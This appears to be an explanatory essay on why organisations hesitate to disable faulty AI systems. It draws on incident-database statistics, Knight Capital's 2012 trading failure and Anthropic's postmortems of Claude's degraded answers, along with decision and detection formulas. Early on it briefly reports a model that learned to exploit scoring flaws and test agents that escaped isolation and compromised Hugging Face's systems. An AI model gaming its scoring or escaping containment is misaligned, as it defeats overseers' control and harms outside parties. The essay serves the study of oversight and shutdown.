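# Why organisations hesitate to disable faulty AI systems

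## What disabling an AI system means and how seldom it happens

Disabling an AI system means stopping some or all of what it does while it is running, either temporarily or permanently. Hospitals, banks, carmakers and government departments now run systems that flag sick patients, drive cars, answer customers and decide how much help disabled people get at home. Sometimes one of these systems starts to go wrong, and the organisation in charge has to decide whether to disable it. Often it doesn't, or it waits minutes, weeks or even years after the first warning, for reasons that tend to seem stronger at the time than in hindsight.

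### Degrees of disabling

The mildest step is a partial restriction, which switches the system off for one feature, place, time or group of users and leaves the rest running. The AI company OpenAI did this in August 2026 with Astra, a model still in development. It paused the internal activities that did not meet its tightened security controls and let development continue, as Oren Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026). A rollback returns a system to an earlier version that its owner believes to work. The AI company Anthropic rolled back the training of its Mythos Preview model in February 2026, after finding that the model had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. A suspension takes the whole system out of service but allows for its return. Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Permanent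 withdrawal ends the use of the system. Twitter permanently withdrew the algorithm that cropped its users' photographs, one of 40 disputed systems that Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied in *The Fall of an Algorithm*.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, divide the range of options more finely for AI models that customers reach over the internet. A developer can block particular users, cap the number of requests per hour, filter the model's output, reduce how much text it can take in at once, or forbid its use where a failure would be dangerous. The more drastic steps are removing the model from the market, cutting power to the machines it runs on, and destroying the model. They list so many options because a narrow restriction breaks fewer of the customers' own products, so a company should find it easier to order one as a precaution.

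Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a non-compliant high-risk system may have to withdraw, disable or recall it. The Act's definition of a recall includes "disabling the use" of systems that customers already have, which differs from only taking a product off sale, since delivered copies can then keep running.

Many responses to a failure, such as an apology, an internal review, a lawsuit or a promise to fix things, don't count as disabling because they leave the system on. Repair is harder to classify, since some repairs require stopping the system and others are done instead of stopping it. In the cases that Johnson and colleagues collected, many owners first tried to repair a system and gave it up only later.

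### What a stop needs

People tend to picture all this as a kill switch, a built-in technical means of halting a system at once. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues that the switch is one of four things a stop needs. There has to be a technical means of interrupting the system. Someone has to hold the authority to use it. There has to be evidence good enough to justify using it. And the people who see the trouble have to be people whose warnings count. (His own terms are technical affordances, interruption authority, epistemic triggers and epistemic standing.)

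A website's owner can disable a chatbot by taking it down. Disabling an agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser, a file system or a payment account, is much more complicated. Perez lists six places where someone could cut off an agent: the model itself, the program's connections to its tools, the server the program runs on, the servers the model runs on, the processors beneath them, and the electricity supply. None of the six is enough alone. If someone stops the model, instructions it has already issued may still go through. If someone cuts off one tool, the program may try another. Different firms usually control these places, and cutting off the agent at any of them does not reverse messages already sent or payments already made.

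Someone may have the means to disable an AI system but not the authority. In one of Perez's hypothetical scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat. The only person in the kitchen is a child, who can see the fire but has no account and no permission to do anything about the agent.

Organisations partly choose how much evidence they require before stopping a system, and they can act on less than one might expect. In July 2026 some 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to be isolated from one another during an internal test, found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, where 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's security team stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. It is easy to act against an outside intruder, but a company that sees odd behaviour in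 its own product, with customers depending on it, is likely to want to know the cause first.

Johnson and colleagues provide the best material on whose warnings count. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that people on Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme, would receive. One of them wrote to ask the state to turn it off and return to assessment by people. State officials resisted, and the state stopped using the algorithm only three years later, after a state court had invalidated it. When an Instagram user described harmful advice from Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, the association's vice-president of communications accused her of lying, then retracted the accusation after an outcry. Oregon's Department of Human Services, by contrast, had been piloting a tool to predict child maltreatment for four years when the Associated Press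 ran a story about it, and decided to halt the pilot two weeks later. A US senator had also contacted the department with questions about racial bias. The people a system affects are often the first to know that something is wrong, and they seem to be the easiest to ignore.

Sometimes nobody stops a machine even when all four conditions are in place. Perez gives an example that doesn't involve AI. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. A marked stop button that anyone could press was beside him, and it took no expertise to see that he was in danger. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. This is an unused stop, meaning that someone could have disabled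 the system and did not. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The button was there both times, but two incidents don't prove that the campaign worked.

### How often anyone stops a faulty system

The fullest count for AI is also Perez's. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms involving AI. A nonprofit has kept it since 2020, modelling it on aviation's incident registers. The May 2026 snapshot held 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to work out his coding rules and gave the other 1,400 to two language models from competing companies, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. For each incident, both models read the same summary and up to eight reports, and neither saw the other's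 answers.

The two models classified each incident by whether the AI was central or incidental to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether stopping it was feasible. Where the models disagreed, Perez either decided the case himself or applied rules he had fixed and deposited beforehand. He dropped 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

In 972 of those, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the remaining 241, one of five mechanisms did.

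| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private organisation's decision, such as a developer's withdrawal of its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from an agency or government | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system, in real time | 32 | 13% |

The built-in technical stop, the nearest thing to a kill switch, was the rarest of the five. Usually an institution had to decide to stop the system. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 after it began producing racist posts, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, and a Brazilian court ordered a halt to facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022.

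The largest group consists of private decisions, which fits what Johnson and colleagues found using a different method. Of the 40 systems they studied, the owners or users had abandoned 24, in most cases by choice. They selected systems that critics wanted abandoned or that had already been abandoned, so this proportion does not show how common abandonment is. Where a court or an executive body forced abandonment, it took far longer, often several years. Lawyers for Medicaid beneficiaries in Idaho worked 2,000 hours to get a settlement. In practice, the decision to disable a system mostly rests with the organisation that built or bought it and has the most invested in keeping it.

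The 80% needs some care, because under Perez's coding rules a withdrawal after the harm is complete does not count as a stop. In 2016 a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child, who was left with a scrape and some bruises, and then went back to its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days. Perez does not count this as a stop, though the mall did disable its robots in the ordinary sense. The rule also seems hard to apply evenly, since Perez does count Uber's suspension of its tests, which came only after a pedestrian had died. The 241 cases are also a poor guide to speed, because a stop need not be prompt or even be what ended the practice. For example, the count includes a court order over Australia's automated "robodebt" scheme, which came after the government had already stopped raising debts by the disputed method.

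The database holds only publicly reported incidents, with a median date in 2024, and it leans towards visible harms such as deepfakes. It will rarely include cases where an engineer notices a fault and switches the system off before anyone gets hurt. Within the database, the share of incidents with no stop is fairly robust. It was 82.6% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically throughout, and it rises to about 86% overall if the contested cases are coded the other way. But because it covers only publicly reported harms, it does not measure how likely an organisation with a faulty system is to leave it running.

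### The 340 and the 632

Perez found that stopping the system was possible in principle in all 972 incidents where nobody did so. In 340 of them, a stop was available but unused, as some person or body could have pressed a switch or invoked a legal power. In the other 632, a stop was absent because some part of the means to stop the system did not exist.

The 340 cases are central to this subject because the operators in them were able to disable the system. The count doesn't show their motives. It groups together operators who saw the fault and took the chance that it would pass, those who saw it and spent a week asking for permission, and those who never noticed it. Telling them apart requires a timeline of each case that shows who knew what, when, and what they feared would happen if they disabled the system.

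The 632 incidents suggest that harmful AI stays on because people lack the authority or technology to stop it, rather than the nerve. In 506 of them, the means existed, but no one had the legal or institutional authority to use it or to make the system's owner use it. Perez's example is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It shaped bail and sentencing decisions in American courts for years while journalists and litigants documented its inaccuracy and racial skew. The courts that heard the challenges didn't halt it, and nobody else had the job of doing so. The law seldom gives anyone that job; only seven of the forty AI laws, standards and company frameworks that Perez surveyed contain a binding stop requirement. In the other 126 incidents, the technology was missing. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry trailer because its cameras did not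 distinguish the trailer from a bright sky, and greater resolve at Tesla would not have stopped the car.

The missing piece varied greatly with the kind of harm. The gap was legal in 92% of cases of economic harm, 90% of societal harm and 83% of informational harm, but in only 20% of cases of physical harm. It was legal in 14% of cases involving systems that act with little supervision. Perez did not plan this breakdown in advance, and it partly reflects his rule of counting deepfakes and similar material spread through platforms as a legal gap.

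The share of systems that were stopped rose with autonomy, from 18% of tools that only return an output to 23% of systems that assist a human decision and 32% of agentic systems. This might mean that organisations are warier of machines that act on their own, or that such machines are more dangerous. Perez says the evidence can't settle which explanation is right, and his coders were least reliable when judging how autonomous a system was.

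The line between 340 and 632 is not very reliable. The two models agreed on what had stopped a system in about 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was only 0.32 on feasibility, where 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. Even when the models agreed, the coding was not always secure. Perez re-read 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and changed his coding in five.

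Most of the difficulty in classifying incidents comes from cases where a company could switch off its own system but had no legal duty to. The stop could be counted as available, because the company had the switch, or as absent, because nobody could make the company use it. The models' classifications differed on this point in 273 of the 972 incidents. Where no other rule settled the matter, Perez counted the stop as available but unused. He calls this the cautious choice, and it is for his purposes, because his thesis is that the law is what's missing. But it may make the 340 too high as a count of hesitation.

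Another of his rules lowers the count of unused stops. It moved 78 disputed incidents to the "absent" side because the harm came from AI-generated content. In some of these, an operator's own system had produced the content, such as posts by the chatbot Grok on X. Grok's operator presumably could have switched it off. Moving all 78 back raises the count to 418. The database contains hundreds of unused stops however the disputed incidents are classified, but the exact figure is not reliable.

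### Who knows how to stop

People also have to know about a stop to use it. In early 2026 ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT audit, security and related fields, asked more than 3,400 people working in those fields around the world how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system because of a security incident. Of those polled, 56% did not know, 32% believed it would take an hour or less, and 7% thought it would take longer. ISACA reported in commentary on the poll that only 12% had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems.

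The poll recorded respondents' beliefs and could not check them. A privacy officer may not know how to halt a customer-service bot that an engineer in the same organisation could stop in a minute, and the 32% who believe their organisation could stop a system within an hour may never have tried. According to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 39% did not know whether a documented process existed, so the true share of organisations with a tested one could be well above 12%. Among the 681 European respondents, 59% could not say how fast their organisation could stop a system and 21% said within half an hour. ISACA (2026) suggested from this that a malfunctioning system could run for longer than half an hour in most organisations, but the answers don't establish that, because some of the 59% may work at organisations that could stop one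 sooner.

The poll can show how widely this knowledge is shared. The respondents work in audit, security and governance and are among the people most likely to be called when a system misbehaves, yet more than half couldn't say how long a halt would take. The question was also about a security incident, where the case for stopping a system is about as clear as it can be. The poll did not ask about less clear cases, such as a chatbot whose answers have been getting slightly worse since last month.

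### Three questions

When an organisation could disable a system and holds off, the delay usually comes down to three questions.

A transient error goes away without repair, while degradation is a lasting or growing fall in the quality of a system's output. The two can look identical at first. There may also be no fault at all, in which case a warning or a stop is a false alarm. Waiting helps to tell these cases apart, but the system keeps acting in the meantime. Waiting also lengthens the detection delay, which is the time between the start of a fault and the organisation accepting that it is real.

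Downtime cost is everything lost while a system is off, including revenue, customers' services that break and the work of starting up again. Microsoft pulled Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled Galactica, a language model that made things up, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been out long enough for many other products to depend on it, and they worry that companies will be less willing to pull models that many products do depend on. The operator and its customers bear the losses from downtime immediately, while the harm from keeping a faulty system running may fall on other people, like the Arkansas patients who lost hours of care.

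Authority to stop is the recognised right to disable a system without asking anyone first. Someone who can see the fault but lacks that right has to find the person who holds it and persuade them to disable the system.

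## Knight Capital in 2012 and the price of waiting for a diagnosis

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of its automated trading systems began sending large numbers of orders that no customer had asked for. Knight left it connected for about 45 minutes while staff looked for the fault, and lost more than $460 million. The software followed fixed rules and was not a learning system, but its operators still had to choose between disabling it at once and first finding out what was wrong. The losses are documented well enough to estimate how much their choice cost.

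Most of the detail comes from the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which sets out the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

### The missed server

The faulty system, SMARS, took customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the exchanges to fill them. Knight was updating it because the New York Stock Exchange was launching a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The programmers also reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order. The flag had once switched on Power Peg and would now switch on the new function.

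Power Peg used to count the shares it had traded and stop when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would send orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers that ran SMARS. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. Seven servers now had the new function behind the flag, and the eighth still had Power Peg.

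The first warning came at about 8:01 on 1 August, when an internal system began emailing a group of Knight staff about an error in SMARS, described as "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 of these emails by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. This was the best time to act, because the flood of orders had not begun and a halt would have interrupted little business. The emails also named the function that was about to cause the trouble, but nobody used them to diagnose it, even after the market opened.

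### Forty-five minutes

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth sent a rapid stream of orders for each one it received, regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but did not pass this on to SMARS. Senior staff saw a large position building up in the "33 Account", where Knight temporarily held trades that it couldn't match to an order.

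The trouble was soon visible outside the firm. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and De La Merced (2012) reported in *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No 'Off' Switch* that volume on the New York Stock Exchange was 12% above its recent average in the first minute of trading and 116% above it by the third. Within minutes, exchange officials and some Knight employees were sending alarmed messages to Knight's managers. Officials telephoned at about 9:35, according to a press report quoted on the news site Slashdot, but Knight's traders and their supervisors had trouble locating the problem in their systems.

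The SEC gives few clock times for what followed. Knight relied mainly on its technology team, which looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. At some point the team rolled back the new code on the seven servers that had it. This must have looked sensible, since the new code was what had changed. But the new code was working, and without it the flag activated Power Peg on those servers too. If SMARS spread incoming orders evenly, about eight times as many would now have triggered the fault. Volume on the exchange peaked at 9:58, at about six times the recent average, possibly because of the rollback.

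Volume then fell sharply and was close to normal by 10:15. According to the SEC, Knight stopped sending the orders, but according to the report on Slashdot, the exchange decided to shut the firm off after calling it several times. By the end, SMARS had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

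### The controls Knight lacked

Traders at other firms were baffled by the delay. Several told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that an executive can normally halt trading with a single command, and one called even a minute or two "an eternity". Two days later, Knight had not explained the delay even to its own staff. Knight probably had some means of cutting SMARS off, but the SEC found that it had no procedures for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned and no guidance telling technical staff when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

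It also lacked the controls that would have made the decision easier, or made it automatically:

- Knight did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it, which would have exposed 212 orders turning into millions.
- The 33 Account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing stopped trading when the account exceeded it. At that morning's average rate the unwanted positions grew by more than $2 million every second.
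- Staff watched the firm's positions on a monitor that sent no alerts and did not display the limits. It also ran late when trading was heavy, so its figures that morning were wrong.
- A cap on order prices did exist, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the opening for the opening auction, and the 212 were of that kind.

Knight already knew how to build automatic stops, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when they passed their profit-and-loss limits. It also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could send out bad orders for other reasons. The SEC (2013) settled with Knight for a $12 million penalty, in its first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

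### The halting threshold

Suppose that staff see something wrong and need *w* minutes to diagnose it. They can halt the system for that time, which costs *D*. Or they can leave it running while they look, which costs *h* for every minute that the fault continues. Let *p* be the chance that the fault persists, and assume that otherwise it is a transient error that does no further harm. The expected cost of leaving the system on is then *p* × *h* × *w*, and halting is cheaper when

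*p* > *D* / (*h* × *w*)

Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. If diagnosis took ten minutes, waiting for it while the fault continued would lose about $100 million. If halting SMARS for those ten minutes would cost $1 million, anyone at Knight who thought there was more than a 1% chance that the fault would last should have halted it immediately.

The formula leaves out two reasons to halt. An organisation that waits and finds a lasting fault usually has to halt anyway, so it suffers the downtime as well as the harm. People who work on a running system can also make it worse, as Knight's engineers did with their rollback.

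A 1% threshold produces many false alarms. An operator who halts the system whenever the chance reaches exactly 1% will be wrong 99 times out of 100. The hundred halts cost $100 million in total, and the one that was needed saves $100 million. The operator breaks even but has to explain 99 unnecessary outages.

### What a halt would have cost

The $1 million is an assumption, and Knight's revenue suggests it is generous. Knight Capital Group (2012) reported revenue of $289.3 million for the second quarter of 2012. That quarter had 63 trading days of 390 minutes each, so the whole firm took in an average of about $118,000 every ten minutes. Its market-making business, which quoted prices and traded with customers, brought in about $46,000 of that. Trading is busier at the opening, but it would have to be more than eight times busier than average for the whole firm to take in $1 million in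 ten minutes. Halting only SMARS would have cost even less, because it carried a small part of Knight's trading. On revenue alone, the threshold therefore falls from 1% to about 0.1%.

If lost revenue is the only cost of a halt, the length of the diagnosis doesn't affect the decision. Lost revenue and harm both grow with every minute, so halting is worthwhile when the probability of a fault exceeds the revenue per minute divided by the harm a fault would do per minute. The length matters when stopping also has a fixed cost, such as restarting the system or explaining the outage to customers. A longer diagnosis then favours halting, because the fixed cost stays the same while the harm from leaving the system running grows.

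*D* includes more than lost revenue. The closest thing to a defence of Knight appeared in Fortune (2012). Many high-speed traders can switch off whenever they sense trouble, but market makers such as Knight have to stay open so that others can trade, a contrast drawn by Bernard Donefer, a professor at Baruch College. Failing in that duty is a real drawback of halting, though Fortune noted that the duty lapses when there is a major error, which this surely was. Knight also risked losing customers if it went offline without warning. AI companies have much the same worries about withdrawing a model. O'Brien and colleagues mention customers moving to a competitor, and legal trouble if the contracts didn't allow for a withdrawal.

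If the fault had an even chance of lasting, a ten-minute halt would have had to cost more than $50 million, about eleven days of revenue for the entire firm, for waiting to be the better choice. Knight lost customers anyway by continuing to trade. Two large brokers, TD Ameritrade and Scottrade, did not resume sending it orders until two days later, and E*Trade had still not done so by then. The third-quarter results (Knight Capital Group, 2012) also show the clients' retreat, as well as the emergency sale of $400 million of new shares that kept the firm in business.

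### When information is worth waiting for

Waiting can still be the right choice. Suppose a check lasting *t* minutes will show for certain whether the fault is going to persist. Halting now costs *D*. Running the check first costs nothing if the fault passes, and *h* × *t* plus *D* if it doesn't. Running the check first is cheaper as long as

*t* < *D* × (1 − *p*) / (*p* × *h*)

The table keeps *D* at $1 million and compares Knight's rate of loss with that of a much slower fault.

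| Chance that the fault persists | Longest check worth waiting for at $10 million a minute | Longest check worth waiting for at $1,000 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 minutes | 69 days |
| 10% | 54 seconds | 6 days |
| 50% | 6 seconds | 17 hours |
| 90% | 0.7 seconds | 2 hours |

When a fault does its damage slowly, it can be reasonable to leave the system on overnight and look at the evidence in the morning. Knight was losing money so quickly that, if a fault was as likely as not, there was only time to glance at a screen before deciding. O'Brien and colleagues cite Knight as an example of how fast automated systems can fail, and point to automatic cut-offs like those that stock exchanges and nuclear plants already have.

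The calculation also holds only if the check requires a running system. Some faults appear only under real traffic, but Knight's eighth server held different code from the other seven, and staff could have found this by comparing the servers with SMARS disconnected. The firm lost roughly $10 million a minute by leaving it connected, when disconnecting it would have limited the cost of the check to that of the downtime.

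Nobody at Knight knew the figure of $10 million a minute at the time. It is an average, calculated by dividing the final loss by 45 minutes, and the losses did not build up evenly. The extra volume was still modest in the first minute. The monitor was running late, and staff couldn't quickly tell what was in the 33 Account because it mixed positions from several sources.

Even a perfect monitor could not have shown Knight's staff the loss, because the loss on an unwanted trade is the difference between its price and what the firm can later get for the shares. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the shares at a discount. Knight might also have hoped to have the trades cancelled, but the exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades in six, according to The Trade. Knight asked the SEC for relief over the following weekend, as Lincoln Daily News (2012) reported, but did not get it. Knight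 first estimated the loss at $440 million, and by October the figure was $461.1 million including related costs.

But staff needed only a very rough estimate of *h*. With even odds and ten minutes of diagnosis, halting is cheaper whenever the harm exceeds $200,000 a minute. The unwanted positions were growing by about $150 million a minute on average, so halting was cheaper if Knight expected to lose more than about 0.13 per cent of their value.

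### Two senses of risk aversion

People often explain this kind of hesitation by saying that organisations are risk averse. The phrase can refer to two different motives.

One reason organisations hesitate is that people fear being blamed for a needless outage. An operator who halts the system at a 1% chance of a fault, and is wrong 99 times out of 100, does the firm no harm on average but is held responsible for each needless outage. The operator may therefore wait for proof even when stopping would lower the firm's expected losses, because the firm bears the losses from waiting.

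The other is dislike of a certain loss. Halting costs *D* for sure, while letting the system run offers some chance of losing nothing. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) argued in *Prospect theory* that people give extra weight to certain outcomes, so they tend to play safe when choosing between a sure gain and a gamble, and to gamble when the alternative is a sure loss. To economists, a risk-averse person prefers a certain outcome to a gamble with the same average, so someone who keeps a faulty system running to avoid the sure cost of an outage is doing the opposite.

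Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on this. With their median estimates, the subjective value of losing an amount *x* is

*v* = −2.25 × *x*^0.88

The exponent is below 1, so each further million hurts a little less than the one before. People also do not take probabilities at face value. Their choices fit a decision weight, which for losses is

*W*(*p*) = *p*^0.69 / (*p*^0.69 + (1 − *p*)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

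This formula turns a 50% chance into a weight of about 0.45 and a 10% chance into about 0.17, so it gives likely losses less weight than their probability and unlikely losses more. The value of a gamble is the subjective value of the loss multiplied by its weight. In the table, a manager can halt a system at a cost of $1 million or leave it running and face one of two gambles. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

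| Choice | Average loss | Decision weight | Subjective value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt, and lose $1 million for certain | 1.0 | 1 | −2.25 |
| Run on, with a 50% chance of losing $2.4 million | 1.2 | 0.454 | −2.21 |
| Run on, with a 10% chance of losing $12 million | 1.2 | 0.170 | −3.41 |

Both gambles cost $1.2 million on average, so a manager who minimised expected cost would halt in either case. A manager who fits these formulas would take the first gamble and refuse the second. The first is a close call, since it feels about as bad as losing $978,000 for certain. The second feels like a certain loss of $1.6 million. (The famous 2.25, which measures how much more losses hurt than gains please, has no effect here because every option is a loss.)

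Dislike of a sure loss can tip a close decision, but it is too weak to explain Knight's delay unless the staff badly underestimated what SMARS was doing. If halting the system costs a certain $1 million and leaving it running carries an even chance of losing $100 million, the same formulas make leaving it running about 26 times as bad as halting it. There is also no evidence that anyone at Knight held back for fear of blame. The SEC's findings suggest that technical staff tried to fix the fault because nobody had told them when to disconnect SMARS.

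The parameters come from individuals in a laboratory. Tversky and Kahneman paid 25 graduate students a flat $25 each to choose between hypothetical gambles and certain amounts of at most $400. The pattern was strong. When the chance of a loss was 50% or more, 87% of choices favoured the gamble, and when it was 10% or less, 80% favoured the certain loss. They also cite an experiment with oil executives that found the same pattern for large but hypothetical sums. Neither experiment involved a committee deciding about a company's money during an emergency. Applying the curve to millions of dollars rather than hundreds is a further assumption, and Tversky and Kahneman call theories of choice "at best approximate and incomplete".

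The two motives should also lead to different mistakes. When a fault will probably last and would do only somewhat more damage than an outage, both favour leaving the system on. When there is a small chance of disaster, the formulas favour stopping, but a manager who fears blame has the most reason to wait, because the alarm will probably be false. Gambling to avoid a sure loss therefore probably doesn't explain why an organisation leaves a system running despite a small chance of disaster. Its managers may fear being blamed for a false alarm, or they may be ignoring the danger altogether, which Tversky and Kahneman say people sometimes do with very small probabilities.

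## Claude's degraded answers in 2025 and 2026 and the problem of passing errors

Staff at Knight could see within minutes that something was badly wrong. Faults in AI models are often harder to see, because a working model makes mistakes too. In August 2025 and again in March 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. Both times there were real faults, and Anthropic took weeks to correct some of them. It later published a postmortem, an engineering account of what went wrong, on each episode. Both are detailed enough for readers to estimate how much of the delay came from not knowing about the faults and how much from reluctance to act.

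### Three overlapping faults in 2025

The first fault began on 5 August, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Anthropic had set up some servers for a coming version of its Sonnet 4 model that could take in a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. A routing error sent some ordinary, shorter requests to those servers, where they got worse answers. The error first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers unintentionally sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, which reached all of its own platforms by 16 September.

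The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use Google's AI chips. A model writes by giving each possible next token a probability and then picking from the likely ones. The wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third fault also affected the choice of the next token. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, but a bug in it sometimes produced completely wrong results. In December 2024, engineers had noticed the most probable token going missing and written a workaround. They removed it on 26 August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, and this exposed the bug.

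| Fault | Models | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September, later on some platforms |
| Nonsensical tokens | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 to 28 August |
| Nonsensical tokens | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| Faulty shortcut | Haiku 3.5 | 26 August to 4 September |
| Faulty shortcut | Opus 3 (probably) | 26 August to 12 September |

Anthropic could act quickly when it recognised a problem. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted a notice in which Anthropic said it had rolled back an upgrade to Opus 4.1 after 56.5 hours of worse answers. The dates match those of the fault that produced nonsensical tokens. If it was the same fault, Anthropic removed it from Opus 4.1 five days before removing it from Sonnet 4, presumably because it had not yet realised that Sonnet 4 had it too.

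Anthropic's last decision about the shortcut was to roll it back on Sonnet 4 as well. Its engineers had investigated at length and could not reproduce the bug there, but they thought it might have affected some requests. The exact method had become nearly as fast as the shortcut, so the threshold for halting was low and a suspicion was enough to act on.

### Why the complaints looked ordinary

Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from normal feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. It had some reason to be sceptical because, as Willison remarked, people often complain that a model has got worse and turn out to be wrong.

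The symptoms also contradicted one another. Three faults were affecting different models on different hardware at different rates. Routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up requests usually went there too. Some people therefore had a long run of bad answers while others had none. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. (Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which reads, writes and runs a programmer's code.)

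The faulty shortcut was especially misleading because its errors came and went with unrelated changes, such as whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools. The same prompt could fail once and work the next time, so the error would often have looked temporary to a user who tried again, although the fault was still there.

Anthropic's standard evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company later admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules protect users, but they kept engineers from the examples they needed by limiting when conversations could be read, particularly those not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change to the servers.

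### How many test items it takes

A simple calculation shows how hard the routing fault was to detect. Suppose that a working model passes 80% of test items and that every request affected by the fault fails. If the fault affects a fraction *f* of requests, the pass rate falls by *d* = 0.8 × *f*. To look for that fall, a team tests one sample of *n* items before the fault and another sample of *n* items after it. The team accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm (a one-sided 5% test), and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall (80% power). It then needs roughly

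*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / *d*²

The numbers in the first bracket are the points on the normal curve for 5% and 80%. The product 0.8 × 0.2 is the variance of one pass-or-fail item, and the 2 is there because both samples vary by chance.

| Share of requests affected | Fall in pass rate | Items needed in each sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.64 points | about 48,000 |
| 16% | 12.8 points | about 120 |

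The fault became 20 times as common and 400 times easier to detect, because *d* is squared. (The formula treats the two samples as equally variable. A more exact version raises the 120 to about 144 and hardly changes the 48,000.)

These figures are optimistic in assuming that every affected request fails. If Claude recovered from three out of four of its mistakes, detecting the fault at its August level would take 16 times as many items, or about 770,000 in each sample.

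A team can also do better by using the same items twice. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, run both versions of a model on identical items and look only at the ones where the result changed. If the two versions are equally good, about as many items should change from pass to fail as from fail to pass. The number of items needed becomes

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *r* / *d*²

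where *r* is the share of items whose result changes in either direction. They give 10% as a typical value when someone has modified a model to run more cheaply. At that rate, detecting the 0.8% fault takes about 15,000 items, each run twice, which is 30,000 answers instead of 96,000.

Most of those changed results have nothing to do with the fault. The same model can give different answers to the same question because tiny rounding errors vary with the hardware and with the other requests the model is processing. If Claude always answered a given item the same way, only the fault could change a result, and about 1,050 items would be enough.

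Anthropic serves millions of users and could presumably have afforded 48,000 test items, but a test of any size would have missed the problem unless it ran on the servers that were failing. Anthropic relied on benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups, and only afterwards promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems its customers use.

### Adding up the evidence

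Comparing two samples works well for a single planned change. A company that changes its systems all the time needs a way to notice a decline whose starting date it doesn't know. One method, from factory quality control, is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. A team takes regular readings, such as the daily failure rate on a fixed set of test items, and keeps a running total of how much worse than normal they are:

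*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *y*ₜ − *k*)

Here *y*ₜ is how far the reading at time *t* is on the bad side of normal, in standard deviations (the usual size of a chance fluctuation). The team subtracts a small allowance *k* each time so that ordinary fluctuations don't build up. The total never falls below zero, and an alarm goes off when it passes a threshold *h*.

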